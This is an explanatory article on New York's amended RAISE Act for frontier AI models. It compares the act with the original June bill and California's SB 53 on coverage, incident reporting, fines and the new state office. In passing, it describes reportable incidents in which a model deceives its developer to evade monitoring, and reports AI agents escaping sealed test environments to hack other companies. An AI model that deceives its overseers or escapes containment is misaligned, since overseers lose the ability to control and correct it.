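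Mark Berman and Gabriel Oberfield, two lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal, thought the law did not go substantively further than California's and described the fines as "modest" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025).

The industry was mostly pleased. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told The New York Times that he still preferred a federal standard but considered "the combination of the Empire State with the Golden State" a big step in the right direction. Anthropic also welcomed having similar laws in two large states, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Their support is understandable because the agreement added little to what both companies already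 had to do in California. The Associated Press reported that Leading the Future accepted the amended version too, but the group still spent millions against Bores.

Advocacy groups disagreed over how much to celebrate. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the New York and California laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". In the week before the signing, the Tech Oversight Project urged Hochul to sign the bill and "Not Water It Down", as the headline of *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025) put it. Hochul weakened the bill, but on 20 December the group still congratulated the sponsors on a "victory over Big Tech AI bullying".

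## How does the amended law differ from the June bill and from SB 53?

The amended law is mostly SB 53 with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, and a state office that can write further rules. The table below compares the official texts. The amended law is in the chapter amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the California text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

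| | June bill | Amended law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on compute for such models | Companies with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Companies with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
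| Harm threshold | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Reasonable protections, security measures and detailed tests | How the company "handles" ten topics, in detail | How the company "approaches" the same ten topics |
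| Unreasonably risky releases | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, or certain events that show an increased risk of it | Certain events that hurt people, catastrophic harm, or a model dangerously deceiving its developer | Certain events that hurt people, catastrophic harm, or a model dangerously deceiving its developer |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
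| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office can also fine companies over registration | Attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation |
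| Rule-making power | None | Broad, including extra reporting duties | Only to accept federal incident rules as a substitute |
| Whistleblower section | No | No | Yes |

### Which companies the amended law covers

The amended law has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety plan.

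The four invented developers from earlier fare differently under the three texts:

| Developer | June bill | Amended law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, with no revenue and one $120 million run above 10^26 operations | All duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Birch, with no revenue and two $60 million models, both above 10^26 operations | None | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Cedar, which spent $6 million distilling another firm's model | None | None | None |
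| Dunmore University, with a $150 million research model above 10^26 operations | None | None, if it is in New York | Depends on its revenue |

Birch shows that the amended law is broader than the June bill in one respect. It drops the $100 million cost test, so a model stays covered even as computing gets cheaper. Dunmore's exemption is narrower because it now applies only to colleges and universities in New York. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, and a big research university can easily have more than $500 million in gross revenue.

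Alder benefits most from the rewrite. Investors' money is not revenue, so Alder could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training and still not be a large developer. Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a revenue test because companies with sales can better afford to comply. But Alder's model would be just as dangerous without customers, and a lab with billions of dollars in the bank can afford to write a safety plan.

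The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose Alder releases its first product in February 2027 and has earned $2 billion by December. It becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2028, so people could use its model for almost eleven months before Alder had to publish a plan. Alder would qualify sooner if a company with enough revenue controlled it, because affiliates' revenue counts.

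Three duties would still bind Alder:

- When it releases a model, it must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

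The short report contains nothing about the model's dangers, and Alder does not have to test for any. If Alder only uses the model internally, it does not have to publish the report, because the amended law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Under the June bill, most internal use also counted as deployment.

The attorney general would also have trouble enforcing these duties. The act's section on fines, like SB 53's, applies only when "a large frontier developer" breaks the rules, so she could not use it against Alder for hiding an incident. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) likewise concludes that the act reserves civil enforcement for large developers.

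### What counts as a catastrophe

The amended law replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk" and roughly halves the number of victims needed to meet the definition. In the Assembly debate, Jake Blumencranz had pointed out that a crash with 87 passengers would fall below the June bill's threshold of 100. Such a crash would exceed the amended law's threshold.

Other changes make the definition narrower. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident. Under the June bill, if a model stole $1 million from each of 1,000 companies over a year, the attorney general could have added up the losses, but now she would have to argue that the thefts were all one incident. A fall in a company's share price also does not count as damage.

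The amended law covers weapons harms only when the model provides "expert-level assistance", whereas the June bill covered any help that "materially enabled" the harm. It also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. Bores had told Labenz that the June bill would have worked this way too, but that was his reading of more general wording.

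When a model acted on its own, the June bill counted any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended law lists only murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks, which leaves out arson, for example. But it adds harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which would include many of the omitted cases.

The amended law drops the June bill's three-part test for other people's crimes. The new test is whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to the harm. Misuse can be foreseeable without being probable, so developers must plan for more kinds of misuse than the old test suggested. This change matters less than it would have in June, because the amended law doesn't ban risky releases.

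### Safety plans and published test results

The amended law drops the June bill's standard of "reasonable" protections. A large developer must instead describe how it handles ten topics, including setting danger thresholds, reducing risks, using outside evaluators, securing unreleased model weights and managing its internal use of its models. A developer could comply with an undemanding plan if the plan is detailed and the developer follows it.

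Developers have a separate legal duty to follow their plans and can be fined if they don't. Whether a developer followed its plan is a clearer question for the attorney general than whether a risk is reasonable. If a company promises that two outside teams will test every model but hires only one, she can show a violation without proving that the model is dangerous. The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

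The amended law requires more disclosure of test results than the June bill, which required companies to keep detailed records of their tests but not to publish them. Large developers now have to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and results when they release a model, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. But they no longer have to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

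Developers must also send the state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the schedule. Internal use can be risky because a company may rely on an unreleased model for months to write code or do research before outsiders know it exists.

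The ban on misleading statements is broader too. The June bill prohibited knowingly false statements in or about the documents it required. The amended law covers any materially false or misleading statement a company makes about catastrophic risk, even in an interview, unless the statement was both reasonable and made in good faith.

### If hackers steal a model and nobody is hurt

Suppose a fifth developer, Elm, has $2 billion in annual revenue and a $300 million model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which makes it a large developer under all three texts. At noon on a Monday, its security team confirms that hackers have copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt. Without its safeguards, the model could help someone make a nerve agent, and whoever has the weights can try to remove those safeguards.

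Under the June bill, the theft would almost certainly count as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. Elm would have to tell the attorney general and the homeland security division by noon on Thursday or risk a fine of up to $10 million.

Under the amended law and SB 53, Elm does not have to report the theft, because stealing weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not require a report either, since it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Even if Elm knew that a terrorist group had its model and was planning an attack, neither law would require it to tell anyone.

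If the thieves use the model three months later to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the theft becomes reportable. New York gives Elm 72 hours from when it determines that the theft is reportable, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so, while California gives it 15 days from discovering the incident. But the hospital may never find out which model the attackers used, and then Elm may not find out either.

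The result could be different if the model itself carried out the theft. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the incident can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it.

Spangler mentions several cases, reported before September 2026, in which companies' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The June bill would probably have required developers to report such an escape, because it covered a model acting on its own in a way that showed increased risk. Under the amended law, a developer would have to report an escape that injured nobody only if the agent had used deception. The developer might not have to report an agent that simply found a hole in the test environment.

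New York's oversight office might be able to close this gap, since it can add reporting requirements by regulation. Elm could object that the office was demanding reports that the Legislature had deliberately left out. Gounardes's account of the negotiations would support Elm, because he says Hochul's office refused to make such thefts reportable.

### If a company's own tests find an unreasonable risk

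Now suppose nobody has stolen anything, but Elm is about to release a new model. Elm's tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that users can get past the safeguards fairly easily. Fixing the problem would take six months, and a rival is about to release a similar product.

The June bill would have prohibited Elm from releasing the model in that condition, or from using it to run its own business. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release and impose a fine of up to $10 million. Elm's test records would have been strong evidence against it. But she would have had to learn about the problem first, and the bill would not have required Elm to send her the records.

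Under the amended law, Elm's legal position depends on what its plan promises. If the plan rules out releasing a model this dangerous, the release breaks the plan and Elm could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. If the plan only commits senior managers to weigh the results before deciding, Elm can release the model after they have done so.

Elm could also change its plan. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could drop the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change a few weeks later. In the meantime, its website might still show the old promise, though leaving it there could violate the ban on misleading statements.

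Elm would still have to publish a summary of its tests and their results by the day it released the model. Customers, journalists and investors could then ask why it was selling the model, and injured people could use the summary in a negligence suit. This publicity is the main pressure that the amended law puts on a company in Elm's position. Elm can redact details, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, to protect public safety, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

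The result in California is nearly the same, except that SB 53 protects safety employees who report the danger. In either state, Alder would have even more freedom than Elm because it does not have to run the tests or publish anything about them.

### Fines, regulators and whistleblowers

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, and it would be negligible for the richest developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the cap as $1 million per violation, but the statute applies that cap only to the first violation and allows up to $3 million for each later one. In both states, the fine depends on how severe the violation is.

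The June bill let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply, but the amended law mentions only fines. She may still be able to get such an order, because the amended law preserves remedies under other laws, and New York's Executive Law lets her seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

New York's office has much more power to write rules than its counterpart in California. It can adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the law, and can consider requiring companies to publish or report more. The statute's examples include providing information after an incident and sending safety plans directly to the office. California's Office of Emergency Services can use its rule-making power under SB 53 only to accept federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for the state's. A separate California department will recommend updates to SB 53's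 definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them.

New York also requires large developers to register, which California does not. A company must disclose its addresses, contact people and major owners, renew the registration at least every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The statute does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, compute or the number of companies.

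As a result, the amended law contains one ban on deploying models. A large developer that has not registered and paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine it $1,000 a day for not registering, or $365,000 a year. Ignoring the ban would therefore cost little for a company earning billions, although the office would also collect the unpaid fees.

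SB 53 has stronger whistleblower protections. It protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on the company's response.

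These protections apply to all frontier developers, so a safety researcher at a lab like Alder would have them in California. The amended New York law has no equivalent, so a researcher there would have to rely on the state's general labour law. James's office issued an alert in September about a whistleblower portal for technology workers, according to Spangler, but a portal does not give anyone new legal rights.

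### Was the June bill ever in force?

Under the 90-day rule in the text published by the New York State Senate, the June bill was in force for eight days, from 19 March 2026 until Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March.

Legislators had begun early enough to avoid this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Bores introduced the amendment in the Assembly the day before the 2026 session opened. The Assembly passed the Senate's matching bill, S8828, eight days before the deadline. But according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the bill did not reach Hochul until 20 March, after the June bill's duties had begun. She signed it a week later as Chapter 96 of 2026.

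From 19 to 26 March, the law required large developers to report safety incidents under the broad June definition and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have sued over a violation, but she is not known to have done so. A case would have been awkward because both chambers had already voted to replace these rules.

The amendment's last sections make its timing a little confusing. The section that moved the starting date to 1 January 2027 took effect when Hochul signed the amendment. The sections that repeal the June text and add the new text take effect on "the same date" as the 2025 law, which had already taken effect once. The sensible interpretation is that the amendment suspended the June text on 27 March and will replace it on 1 January. The drafters probably expected Hochul to sign before 19 March, in which case the June duties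 would never have started.

### How the state has prepared for January 2027

The statute refers only to "an office" within the Department of Financial Services. The department regulates banks and insurers in New York and wrote the 2017 cybersecurity rules that Bores had cited as a model. Hochul named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, and announced it early in 2026 with duties beyond administering the RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) described it as overseeing the state's AI and digital technology laws.

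Hiring took longer, and Hochul announced Marc Gilman as the office's first full-time employee on 21 September, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His experience is useful for checking whether companies have filed adequate documents. The office will also need people who have run tests for dangerous models to judge whether a company's tests could detect one.

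The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, giving developers just over seven weeks to register. It will publish a list of registered companies, which will be the first official count of the companies the law covers, a number people argued about throughout 2025.

James's enforcement unit is also new. EconoTimes reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead it and that it was still hiring in November. The unit will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy.

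The office does not appear to have published draft rules by early December. Companies can comply without them because the statute sets out the main duties in some detail. But they do not yet know whether the office will require more than the Legislature did. The law also requires the office to set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents, and a confidential way for large developers to submit their quarterly summaries.

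Most of what the office learns will not be made public. Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, and the first annual report, with anonymised information about incidents, is due in 2028. But the office may share reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential reports securely between states. This could help California, which might otherwise wait 15 days to learn of an incident that a developer may have to report to New York within three.

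### Hochul's "kill switch"

At the September news conference, Hochul suggested the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. Spangler notes that Newsom had made similar proposals in California. In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had proposed a bill requiring developers to be able to slow down, suspend or completely shut down an AI system.

Hochul's suggestion returned to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which Bores had left out of the RAISE Act from the start. She had negotiated a weaker version of his bill the previous December, so the suggestion shows how much the politics had changed in nine months.

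The new office probably could not order companies to build a kill switch, because its power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, and a kill switch is a technical safeguard. It could more plausibly require developers to disclose whether they have one and how they have tested it. It could also use its annual report to recommend making kill switches mandatory, but the Legislature would have to pass that requirement.

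### Federal challenges

Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Nine months later, Spangler described the task force in his report on Gilman's appointment but mentioned no lawsuit against New York. A White House official told the newspaper that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

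New York's law now resembles California's, so it is harder to single out New York as the most restrictive state. The laws differ most in New York's 72-hour deadline, registration requirement and rule-making power for the office. A compelled-speech claim would mainly concern the published safety plans and risk summaries, which both states require, so a ruling against one state's law would threaten the other's.

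The amended law also lets the office allow companies to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's, if the federal standard is at least as strict and the companies send the state copies of their reports. The standard can come from a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate New York's law. The provision applies only to incident reports, so New York would still require safety plans unless Congress or a court overrode that part of the law.
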